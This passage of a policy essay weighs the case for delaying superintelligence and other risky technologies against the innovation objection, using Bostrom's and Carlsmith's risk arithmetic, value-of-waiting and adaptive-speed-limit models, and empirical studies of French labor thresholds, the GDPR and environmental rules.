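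Defenders of an early launch can answer that a delay also leads to deaths, and that not all of those who die agreed to wait. But an early launch could kill people who wanted to wait, whereas a delay leaves those who wanted to launch with the life they could already expect. Growiec and Prettner warn that in practice the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take such risks.

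### Who would gain

An average hides large differences in what people have to gain. Bostrom writes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to people who are badly off would therefore mean an earlier launch.

Jones's formula similarly implies that people with lower incomes can rationally accept more risk. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is a person's consumption relative to the average. That is 6 years for someone at the average and 2.5 for someone at half the average. With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 2%, the person at the average should refuse, but the person at half the average should accept.

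The argument works only if poorer people receive their share of the growth. One commenter on Bostrom's paper feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that nobody would have an economic reason to do so once machines did every job better, but the first answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others. None of the main calculations includes an outcome worse than death. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, Bostrom's limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

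### Whether the benefits would arrive

To reach 97%, Bostrom also assumes that superintelligence will certainly deliver very long lives if it does not kill everyone. Suppose the chance of that is only 10%, and people otherwise live their usual 40 years. Survivors would then live an average of 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40), so the limit would be 77%. Discounting future years at 3% as well would lower it to about 7%. Doubt about the benefits therefore matters much more to someone who discounts future years than to someone who counts them in full.

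Superintelligence may also not be the only way to get the benefits. One commenter asked why Bostrom had not estimated the probability that ordinary medicine would greatly extend lifespans in the next few decades. In reply to a different comment, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to launch later. According to his paper, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Most people alive today could then expect to live to see the launch, which would be much less risky by then.

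## The objection that restraint hinders innovation

An ideal planner would compare the gains from going ahead with those from waiting. Public arguments about restraint often leave out that comparison. People who raise the innovation objection often treat the slowdown itself as reason enough to reject a restraint, and they usually add a general rule about who bears the burden of proof.

### Permission and precaution

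Thierer (2016) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that developers should normally be free to try new technologies without asking officials first. He thinks anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems as they appear. Thierer wrote the book at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, and applied the idea mainly to networked technologies such as drones and driverless cars. He accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary, but only after a strict comparison of benefits and costs.

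Thierer argues against the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that society should hold back an innovation until its developers can prove it harmless. Many versions are weaker. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) points out that many critics fault the principle for what it leaves out, such as how to weigh the trade-offs of precaution. It adds that neither side has a widely shared definition of technological harm.

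Cass Sunstein's more basic criticism, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution itself, because every option carries some risk. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until nobody doubts its safety protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die without it. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives clear guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others. He still favors precaution against catastrophes, particularly when nobody can estimate the odds, provided regulators also consider the costs and dangers of the precaution.

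In 2004, the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable. Under it, anyone proposing a restriction should count the opportunities it would give up and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. The principle can also support restraint, because a large enough harm, even an unlikely one, justifies a restriction that gives up major opportunities.

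Thierer, Sunstein and More all call for comparing benefits and harms. The burden of proof matters most when nobody can make that comparison, because a developer may then take the risk under Thierer's rule but not under strong precaution.

The innovation objection itself combines five claims, and any of them can be true of one restraint and false of another.

### Delay costs lives and wealth

Bostrom's argument that people die while they wait for superintelligence is the strongest version of this claim. It succeeds only if the danger falls too slowly during the delay to make up for those deaths. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, estimates how fast the danger would have to fall. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, starts from two background risks:

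- About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%.
- The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI is about 0.1%.

Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of losing control of AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks yearly reductions of this size are quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades.

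Bostrom assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%, which he gets by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years people have left on average. That rate would raise the threshold to about 2.5 points for people alive today. Carlsmith's figure is the share of people who die in a year now, so it is the better guide to a short delay. Over a longer delay, today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

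Carlsmith also criticizes some supporters of restraint for treating it as worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast delay reduces that risk. If the risk is 1% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the gain is 0.1 percentage points. That only just offsets the year's background risk to civilization and is well below the 0.75% of people who die each year.

In Thierer's version of the claim, precaution reduces wealth through fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. The size of this loss depends on whether the restraint postpones a benefit or prevents it. A drug that arrives a year late still helps every later patient, but if a company never starts, its idea may never be developed.

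### Work moves to less careful places

Thierer uses the term "global innovation arbitrage" for innovators' ability to move to countries with more welcoming rules. Whether such a move defeats a restraint depends on where the harm would fall. If a country's rules drive out a factory that might explode, the country loses jobs but is no longer at risk from an explosion. If the technology could cause global harm, the country loses the jobs and remains in danger. The objection that innovators will move abroad is therefore most serious for catastrophic risks, where the case for restraint is also strongest.

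Moving the work abroad increases the total danger only if enough of it moves and the work is sufficiently more dangerous there. If the risk is proportional to the amount of work, and half of the work moves while the rest stops, the work must be more than twice as dangerous in the new location for the total danger to increase. If only a tenth moves, it must be more than ten times as dangerous.

Some technologies are also hard to move beyond governments' reach. Carlsmith notes that frontier AI depends on large data centers and on advanced chips from a few companies, so countries that control the chip supply can restrain developers elsewhere. But he criticizes people who worry about AI safety for being too reluctant to admit that restraint could make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian countries. How much of that lead they would lose depends partly on whether their rivals would keep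 developing AI.

### Regulators know too little too early

Thierer argues that wisdom comes from experience, including mistakes, and that people usually find ways to adapt to new technologies. In *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation*, a note for a Canadian think tank, Bentata and Bouzou (2026) criticize the European Union's AI Act for requiring companies to estimate how likely their products are to infringe people's fundamental rights, and how badly. They say no business can do this, because so much depends on how customers use the product.

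This claim is only half of the Collingridge dilemma. Waiting for experience makes sense only if the evidence will arrive while governments can still act on it. *The Closing Window* describes several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Ignorance is therefore a poor reason to do nothing. It may instead justify starting with measures that keep later restraint possible, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes".

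If a risk can't be estimated, nobody can show that it is small either. Bentata and Bouzou would keep special oversight for the AI systems that are hardest to control and rely on ordinary liability for the rest. That division suits harms a company could pay for. Liability would fail for a catastrophe because the damages would exceed the company's assets, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

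### Rules entrench large firms

Complying with a rule often costs a small company more per employee than a large one. Bentata and Bouzou cite a study for the European Commission that put the cost of a risk-management system at up to €240,000 for a business with one employee and €401,000 for one with 100. The one-person business would pay about 60 times as much per employee. Bentata and Bouzou expect the AI Act to keep out new companies, as they believe Europe's privacy law did.

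These figures matter little for a rule that covers only frontier developers, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily afford €401,000. Regulators can exempt smaller companies from many other rules too. But an exemption is dangerous if a small company could cause a catastrophe.

When small firms leave an industry, it is not always a loss. The Texas bond rule for oil producers suggests that some survive only because they do not pay for the damage they cause.

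Carlsmith worries more about concentrated power than about market share. Within a country, he argues, a regulator can approve a product without making it or merging the companies that do, as the US aviation authority does with aircraft. Rival states, however, may not trust an international inspector with their technical secrets. An international agreement could therefore push AI development into a single shared project, or rely on one dominant country for enforcement. Carlsmith considers this concentration of power one of the most serious ways restraint could do more harm than good.

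### Temporary limits become permanent

The economist Milton Friedman wrote that "Nothing is so permanent as a temporary government program." This applies to limits on technology only if people keep them after their benefits have disappeared, as regulators who fear blame for an accident may well do. Many countries' bans on human cloning, for example, have lasted for decades and seem unlikely to end soon.

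The AI researcher Katja Grace disputes the claim in the case of AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers the risk of a very long stop low. She writes that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, "you’re probably not going to forget about it". She compares the worry to someone on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

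Cloning is a weak counterexample to Grace's argument because few people want cloned children, while companies and armed forces would have strong reasons to restart AI development. But a valuable technology can stay banned for a long time if the people who would benefit from it have little influence.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion for another reason. He thinks a ban on AI would be hard to maintain for decades. He cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in just over two years. Carlsmith also thinks giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake.

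A critic who believes that developers, if restrained, will always find somewhere else to work cannot easily also argue that the world would lose the technology for good. A single country might lose it, but that country could also change its mind after seeing others prosper.

The design of a limit also matters. A limit with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it, while a moratorium that lasts until developers meet a condition can end only if they can meet it. Carlsmith warns against conditions such as a formal proof of safety, because the world remains exposed to other dangers while it waits.

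Grace also argues that regulating dangerous AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much, and that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down. Her argument holds if the danger is large and a delay does little harm. Someone who rejects either premise can agree with her about permanence and still oppose a stop.

### The value of waiting

A restraint can clearly slow innovation and still be worth having. Suppose a new technology is worth 200 if it is safe, which has a 90% chance, and costs 1,000 if it is dangerous. Once someone deploys it, nobody can withdraw it. A year's delay costs 10 if the technology is safe. The expected values are:

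deploy now: 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80

wait, and learn the truth: 0.9 × 190 = 171

wait, and learn nothing: 0.9 × 190 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 71

The value of waiting is the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open until people know more. Here, waiting a year is worth 91 if people learn the truth in that time and −9 if they learn nothing. Slowing innovation causes an expected loss of 9 in both cases, so the slowdown alone does not determine whether the delay is a mistake. The difference comes from being able to cancel the technology if it proves dangerous, which avoids an expected loss of 100.

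Most investigations fall somewhere in between. If q is the chance that a year of study exposes the danger when there is one, waiting is worth 71 + 100q. This is more than 80 if q is above 9%, so a study that would miss the danger nine times out of ten is still worth the delay, though only just.

False alarms raise that threshold. If the study has a 50% chance of catching a real danger but leads society to abandon a safe technology 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 171 − 50 = 86.8, only slightly more than deploying now. At a false-alarm rate above 24%, deploying now is better. So critics who think regulators panic easily have a reasonable argument, but it depends on how often regulators raise false alarms.

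The same calculation shows when to stop waiting. The results below assume that each year of waiting has a 50% chance of exposing a real danger, produces no false alarms and loses another 10.

| Years of waiting | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 121 |
| 2 | 137 |
| 3 | 140.5 |
| 4 | 137.75 |

The best plan is to wait three years and deploy if nobody has found a danger. In that case, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen from 10% to about 1.4%, and the benefits lost by waiting another year would outweigh the value of further study.

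### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a harmful use. If it does, it causes damage in every sector using it, and the damage grows with the technology's capability. Some of those sectors cannot switch back.

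Let μ be the current probability that such a disaster will ever happen, λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η the chance that a sector cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

this year's gain from switching > μ × λ × η × (the lasting loss from being unable to switch back).

As years pass without a disaster, μ, the probability that one is coming, falls and more sectors should switch to the technology. In the main example, μ starts at 20% and a coming disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive, so μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back and that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

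If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. The formula implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. A faster-improving technology therefore becomes worth using sooner in the sectors where it is least harmful, but later in those where it is most harmful.

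The wait is longer in the most harmful sectors for two reasons. A more capable technology would do more damage if it went wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay is a small loss compared with a permanent one. When the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt it sooner.

Irreversibility is essential to these results. If every sector could switch back (η = 0), each should adopt the new technology as soon as it performed better. The long delays also depend on both technologies starting out equally good, so that society loses nothing at first by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

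When companies bear only part of the damage, they adopt a new technology too early, and sometimes sectors adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow adoption but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting sectors where the technology would do less harm choose when to adopt it, and keeping it out of the others until a set date.

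### Learning through use

The economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that learning about a technology's harms needs only time. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harms come to light only if people use the technology. Laboratory tests may show that a social media algorithm works as intended, but not how millions of people will change their behavior in response to it.

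In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two years. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 each year and, if the AI is harmful, damage of 4 each year. If the harm can be discovered only through use, the chance of discovering it in the first year equals the share of the economy that adopts the AI. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first year, ignoring time discounting, for two starting estimates of the chance that the AI is harmful. It assumes that lab tests have a 50% chance of exposing the harm.

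| How the planner learns | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| Through use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Through use, irreversible | 67% | 43% |
| In the lab, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

At a 28% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose money in the first year. If adoption is reversible, it is still worth adopting the AI everywhere to learn whether it is harmful, because the planner can drop it if it is. If adoption is irreversible, a partial trial is better, because whatever the planner adopts in the first year will remain in the second. If adoption is irreversible but a laboratory can learn whether the AI is harmful, the planner should wait.

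Thierer's faith in trial and error therefore suits technologies that people can withdraw and whose harms appear only in use, but not those that could cause a catastrophe. In Gans's model, the first year's damage is bad but bearable, and the planner always has a second year to act on what they have learned. Gans applies the model mainly to harms with precedents, such as job losses and misinformation. People can't rely on wide use to learn about a danger if the first clear evidence of it could be the catastrophe itself.

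The two kinds of learning also call for different investments. Gans recommends better laboratory tests, which could replace some risky learning through use. He also suggests paying for research on several designs of AI at once, so that another is available if the leading one proves harmful.

### Adaptive speed limits

People learn about most technologies partly as time passes and partly by using them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for both. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society because its payoffs are convex.

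Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then makes that pace the maximum for the company, which may go slower. The maximum changes as time and use bring new evidence.

Their first theorem is that no policy gives society a better guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the company knows and however keen it is to gamble. The company may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and in that case no policy can do better than the regulator's own path, so no policy can guarantee more. The speed limit never does worse than that path, because the company can depart from it only by going slower, and if a company that likes to gamble sees a reason to slow down, society has an even stronger one.

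In the earlier example, suppose the developer receives a fifth of the 200 gain and bears 0.2% of the 1,000 loss. It would hold back from an immediate launch only if it thought the chance of danger was above 95%, although society should hold back at anything above 17%.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Some other policies offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later have reason to replace them. Companies that expected this could change their behavior to influence the next policy. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the full guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

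The theorems rely on two assumptions: that the company is less cautious than society, and that the regulator cares about the worst case. A regulator who knew how companies usually behave might get better results on average with a tax. The regulator must also be able to observe the technology's scale and enforce a limit on it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how to do that and who should set the limit.

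The theorems also don't determine how strict the limit should be. A regulator who thinks the technology is very dangerous would set it at zero, and an optimistic one might set it so high that it never affects anyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. But that outcome does not prove that going ahead was the better choice given what people knew then.

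*How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, is close to a working version of such a limit. AI companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that outsiders can inspect. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models. Auditors would check the shares, and capability tests would show whether the rule was working. In the proposal, a pause is a stopgap until such rules are ready.

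### What a successful objection has to show

Someone who opposes a particular restraint because it would slow innovation needs answers to these questions:

- How much does a delay cost, and does it postpone the benefit or destroy it?
- How likely is the extra time to expose or reduce the danger? In the example of the irreversible technology, the objection succeeds if a year's study has less than a 9% chance of exposing a real danger.
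- How often would regulators stop a safe technology by mistake?
- If people can learn about the harm only by using the technology, could they withdraw it before the harm became catastrophic?
- How much of the work would move elsewhere, and how much more dangerous would it be there?
- Could a narrower restraint, such as one that exempts small companies or expires on a set date, give most of the protection at a lower cost?

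## What studies show about rules and innovation

The innovation objection rests partly on the factual claim that rules reduce innovation enough to matter. Economists have tested this claim by studying labor law, data protection, drug approval and pollution limits. Some found a substantial loss, while others found little loss or a gain. They disagree partly because they measured different things.

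### Measuring innovation

Nobody can count innovation directly, so researchers use substitutes.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions that someone wants to protect | Some industries patent far more than others, and many patents are trivial |
| Research spending | Effort, not results | The figure may include the cost of complying with rules |
| New firms and venture capital | Willingness to bet on new ideas | Both also depend on interest rates and capital markets |
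| New products on sale | What reaches buyers | Copies and failures count as much as successes |
| Surveys | Products that firms consider new | Firms misreport, and many do not reply |

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) give several of these warnings in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They add that researchers observe only the startups successful enough to survive, so a study may miss the firms that a rule hurt most.

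Finding the cause of a change in innovation is harder than measuring the change. New rules usually arrive alongside other economic and political changes, and the rules' effects may take years to appear. Strictly regulated countries also differ from others in their capital markets, universities and industries. Causation could also run the other way, if innovative countries choose lighter rules. The most convincing studies therefore compare similar firms, only some of which face the rule.

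### French firms with 49 employees

French law requires firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to study 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007.

The share of firms with patents rises almost in a straight line with firm size, but drops just below 50 employees. To check that the rule was responsible, the economists looked at what happened when foreign demand for a firm's exports grew. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, apparently because success would have pushed them over the threshold.

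Above 50 employees, patents still rise with size, but the slope is only 0.949 times as steep. The economists treat the duties as a tax τ on profits, which their model links to the slope by

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)) = 0.949.

η measures how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. At the preferred value of 1.5, the tax is about 2.6%. In the model, a tax of this size reduces total innovation by 5.7% and lowers France's yearly growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The lost innovation is equivalent to permanently cutting consumption by at least 2.2%.

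The drop just below the threshold is strong evidence that the duties discourage innovation, but the estimated 5.7% loss is much less certain. About four-fifths of that loss comes from firms innovating less at a given size, including firms well past the threshold, where the estimate depends on the flatter slope and the model. With the tax held fixed, the loss is 9.2% if η is 1.3 and 2.9% if η is 2. The loss varies even more with statistical uncertainty about the tax, ranging from 1% to 10.5% across the middle half of the tax's plausible values.

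The French duties also apply to a firm regardless of what it invents. Their effects show that making growth less profitable can reduce innovation in general. A restraint on one dangerous technology leaves firms free to work on others, so its effect could be larger in that field and smaller elsewhere.

### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricts how firms use personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of yearly revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

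The missing new apps probably mattered more than the ones that disappeared, which accounted for only about 3% of total use. The use of new groups of apps, as a share of the market, fell by 45%, almost as much as their number. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would have dropped only the least promising ones, and total use would hardly have changed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

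There was some benefit of that kind. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of the decline continued an earlier trend.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. About 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the following year, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. The law may have had worldwide effects, since it covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, or something else may have caused the apps to disappear.

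Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the apps disappeared because Google had begun to clear outdated ones from its store. Almost 117,000 vanished in one day in March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store showed no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter. But Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules, so either the law or Google's removals could explain this pattern.

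The evidence on new apps is stronger because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store. A Google policy cannot explain the drop there, although a maturing market might. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven reported deciding not to launch an app they had already developed. This is more direct evidence that the law prevented some products.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors less often acted as lead or sole investors after the GDPR. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the same research, American investors' monthly deals with EU ventures fell from about 80 to about 50, while their deals at home increased. European investors made fewer deals on both sides of the Atlantic, which is harder to attribute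 to the law's costs to European startups.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which firms that relied heavily on EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline. Lower profits leave less money for research, but the study does not show how much innovation was lost.

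### Environmental rules and the Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can encourage firms to innovate. Others have since divided this idea, the Porter hypothesis, into three versions. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, define them as follows:

- The narrow version holds that rules steer innovation in a particular direction without necessarily increasing the total.
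- The weak version holds that rules cause some innovations that would not otherwise have happened.
- The strong version holds that rules make firms, and perhaps the whole economy, more productive.

Writers use "narrow" in different ways. *Regulation and Innovation*, a 2025 review by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah for the UK's Innovation and Research Caucus, uses it for the claim that flexible rules encourage more innovation than rigid ones.

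The weak version has fairly good support. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre tested it using the EU's carbon market in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016). The market covers only plants above certain sizes, so they could match regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. They found that the carbon market increased low-carbon patents among regulated firms by as much as 10% and did not reduce their other patents. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah list a study linking stricter rules in China to more patents for pollution control. But a study of American manufacturers from 1983 to 1992 found that closer monitoring and enforcement gave them no extra incentive to innovate.

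The strong version is more controversial. One of the European studies in the review found that environmental rules increased patents but had no effect on productivity. A theoretical objection is that a firm should not need a rule to make it pursue an innovation that pays for itself. Porter answered that outside pressure can overcome inertia within a firm. Firms may also hold back because rivals could copy their work, or because an innovation pays off only if others invest too, as with electric cars and chargers, which depend on each other.

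Meyers and de Streel wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators. They found very little research on whether the hypothesis applies to digital rules. They suspect that digital rules harm innovation more than environmental rules do, because digital technology changes faster and less predictably and new ideas often come from unexpected firms. The GDPR did not create the thriving European privacy technology industry that its supporters had hoped for.

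### The gap between Europe and the United States

The EU spends a smaller share of its GDP on research than the United States. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, attributes only 1.7% of that gap to regulatory strictness, although many politicians and executives blame regulation.

They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how research intensity varies with six factors. In a decomposition of this kind, the share of the gap that a factor explains is roughly

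share = b × (US level − EU level of the factor) / (US − EU research intensity),

where b is how much research intensity changes with the factor. Fragmented capital markets explain 51% of the gap, the mix of industries 48% and public research spending 34%. The 95% confidence interval for regulation runs from −4.0% to 9.7%. Even 9.7% of the 2023 gap would be only about 0.14% of GDP.

The method behind those figures has serious problems. The paper measures strictness with an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers matters such as licensing and state ownership. The index does not measure the GDPR, the EU's AI Act or environmental law, which are the rules the paper sets out to examine.

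The 1.7% also leaves out any effect that regulation may have through the other five factors, which the estimate holds constant. If strict rules discouraged technology firms from growing in Europe, the decomposition would count the result under the mix of industries. Similarly, European capital markets are fragmented partly because national laws differ.

The coefficient for regulation is also puzzling because it is slightly positive. Stricter countries spent slightly more on research, though the difference is not statistically significant. If the EU is the stricter of the two, as the paper argues, a positive coefficient would mean that regulation narrows the gap instead of explaining part of it.

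Tomić and Dragičević also compare patents before and after three EU policies. After the GDPR, European patents in computer security and cryptography grew by 23%, against 47% for American ones. Among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, European patents grew by 71% and American ones by 44%. They treat this restriction as a test of quality, but it also favors regions where teams often cross national borders, since a team from France and Germany can qualify while one from California and Texas cannot. A privacy law also makes these technologies more valuable, so these patents could grow even while many ordinary apps disappeared.

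In another test, they compared Europe with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path before the GDPR. Europe's result was 4.6 percentage points lower than the mix would predict. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the test on 11 other countries. Europe ranked third of 12, for a p-value of 0.25. Even if Europe had ranked first, the p-value would have been 1/12, or about 0.08, so the test could not have met the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

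The comparison for the AI Act is even weaker. European AI patents grew faster than American ones, but the "after" period covers only 2021, when the Act was still a proposal; the EU adopted it in 2024. For the European Green Deal, a climate program, patent growth coincided so closely with new subsidies that the researchers could not separate the effect of the rules from that of the subsidies.

The paper gives good reasons to doubt that regulation is the main cause of Europe's lag, since capital markets and research funding clearly matter. It does not show that the GDPR or the AI Act did no harm. Patents and research spending rose in Europe after each policy, but they might have risen more without it.

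### How much innovation, and of what kind

A rule can change both what firms invent and how much they invent. The table shows where researchers did and did not find a loss of innovation.

| Rule | Reported by | Innovation that fell | Innovation that held up or grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| French duties at 50 employees | Aghion and colleagues | Incremental patents | Radical patents |
| GDPR | Meyers and de Streel | Radical innovation | Incremental innovation |
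| UK environmental rules | Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah | Non-environmental research | Environmental innovation |
| EU carbon market | Calel and Dechezleprêtre | None found | Low-carbon patents |

The French and GDPR results are opposite, possibly because the rules are designed differently. A French firm that is going to pass 50 employees wants to grow well beyond that number, so it has little use for a small improvement. Under the GDPR, a firm may find it easier to adjust a product that already complies than to work out how the law applies to something entirely new.

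Researchers may move to other work when a rule restricts their field, so counting only that field can overstate the total loss. Counting only the field that a rule promotes can hide a loss elsewhere, as in the British case. Neither count measures whether the new work is worth more than the old. Someone who wants a safer technology may accept fewer inventions if more of them are safe, but needs evidence that the rule moves people toward safer work.

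### Which rules do the least damage

The pattern varies by industry and by type of rule. In telecommunications, Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report that strict rules on prices and market access tend to reduce innovation. Rules on information security have increased it by creating demand for security products. In pharmaceuticals, approval rules add cost and delay. A study covering 1960 to 1980 found that they reduced research productivity at small firms, while large firms gained from weaker competition, which supports the claim that rules can entrench large companies. But the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encouraged pharmaceutical research by rewarding work on rare diseases.

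Meyers and de Streel conclude that rules are most likely to help when they correct a specific market failure and firms have a workable alternative to the restricted activity. They recommend setting demanding goals, letting firms choose how to meet them and giving firms enough time to adapt. Rules that are too weak can impose costs without changing what firms do, while overly strict ones can drive firms out of the market.

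These conditions are hard to meet for some catastrophic risks. A power company can respond to a carbon price by switching fuels, but a developer that has to stop work on a dangerous technology may have no close substitute. The case for such restraint then has to depend on the danger it prevents, not on the innovation it encourages.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that uncertainty about rules is far more disruptive than regulation itself. A firm that does not know what the law will require has reason to postpone investments it cannot reverse, just as a society has reason to postpone an irreversible technology. In one study they cite, the first medical device of a new kind took about a third longer to get through US approval than later devices of that kind. The delays shrank when regulators published objective guidance.

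Their evidence supports the claim that uncertainty is harmful, but it gives weaker support to the claim that uncertainty does more harm than strictness. To compare the two, a study would have to vary both in the same industry. The first device of a new kind is also harder to assess, regardless of the rules. Some of their other evidence concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, not technology regulation.

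Still, a clear limit with a known end date is likely to cost less than an equally strict one that regulators might change at any time. This is a problem for adaptive speed limits, which are meant to change as evidence arrives. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by announcing in advance which test results would raise or lower the limit.

### Direct evidence on AI rules

Very little research measures how AI rules affect innovation. *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (Nonnecke, 2025) compares the number of AI laws in each US state with how often people there searched for ChatGPT and two similar tools. Nonnecke, who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that state laws do not reduce public interest and may even increase it. But a state with many technology workers may have both more AI laws and more searches. Searches also measure interest in existing products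 rather than the invention of new ones.

*Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, uses much better data, covering AI policies and patents in 42 countries. It found that AI scientists became less productive after their governments introduced policies to support AI, possibly because the scientists moved to a different kind of work. This suggests that promoting a technology can also have unexpected effects, but the study does not measure the effect of restrictions.

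The AI Act is too new for much evidence about its long-term effects, so the debate over AI rules relies heavily on evidence from the GDPR. But the GDPR regulates personal data and affects thousands of small firms, which makes it a poor guide to the drawbacks of limiting frontier AI.

### Catastrophes missing from the data

All of these studies concern ordinary rules. The French duties amount to a tax of about 2.6%, and a model built around a tax of that size can't predict the losses from halting a technology completely. A halt could prevent all of the work it covers, at least for a time, and the wider losses would depend on what else relied on that work.

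The usual measures also count harmful inventions as gains. A patent on a method for making a virus more contagious adds as much to a patent count as one on a vaccine. A rule that prevented only the first would lower the count, even though it worked as intended.

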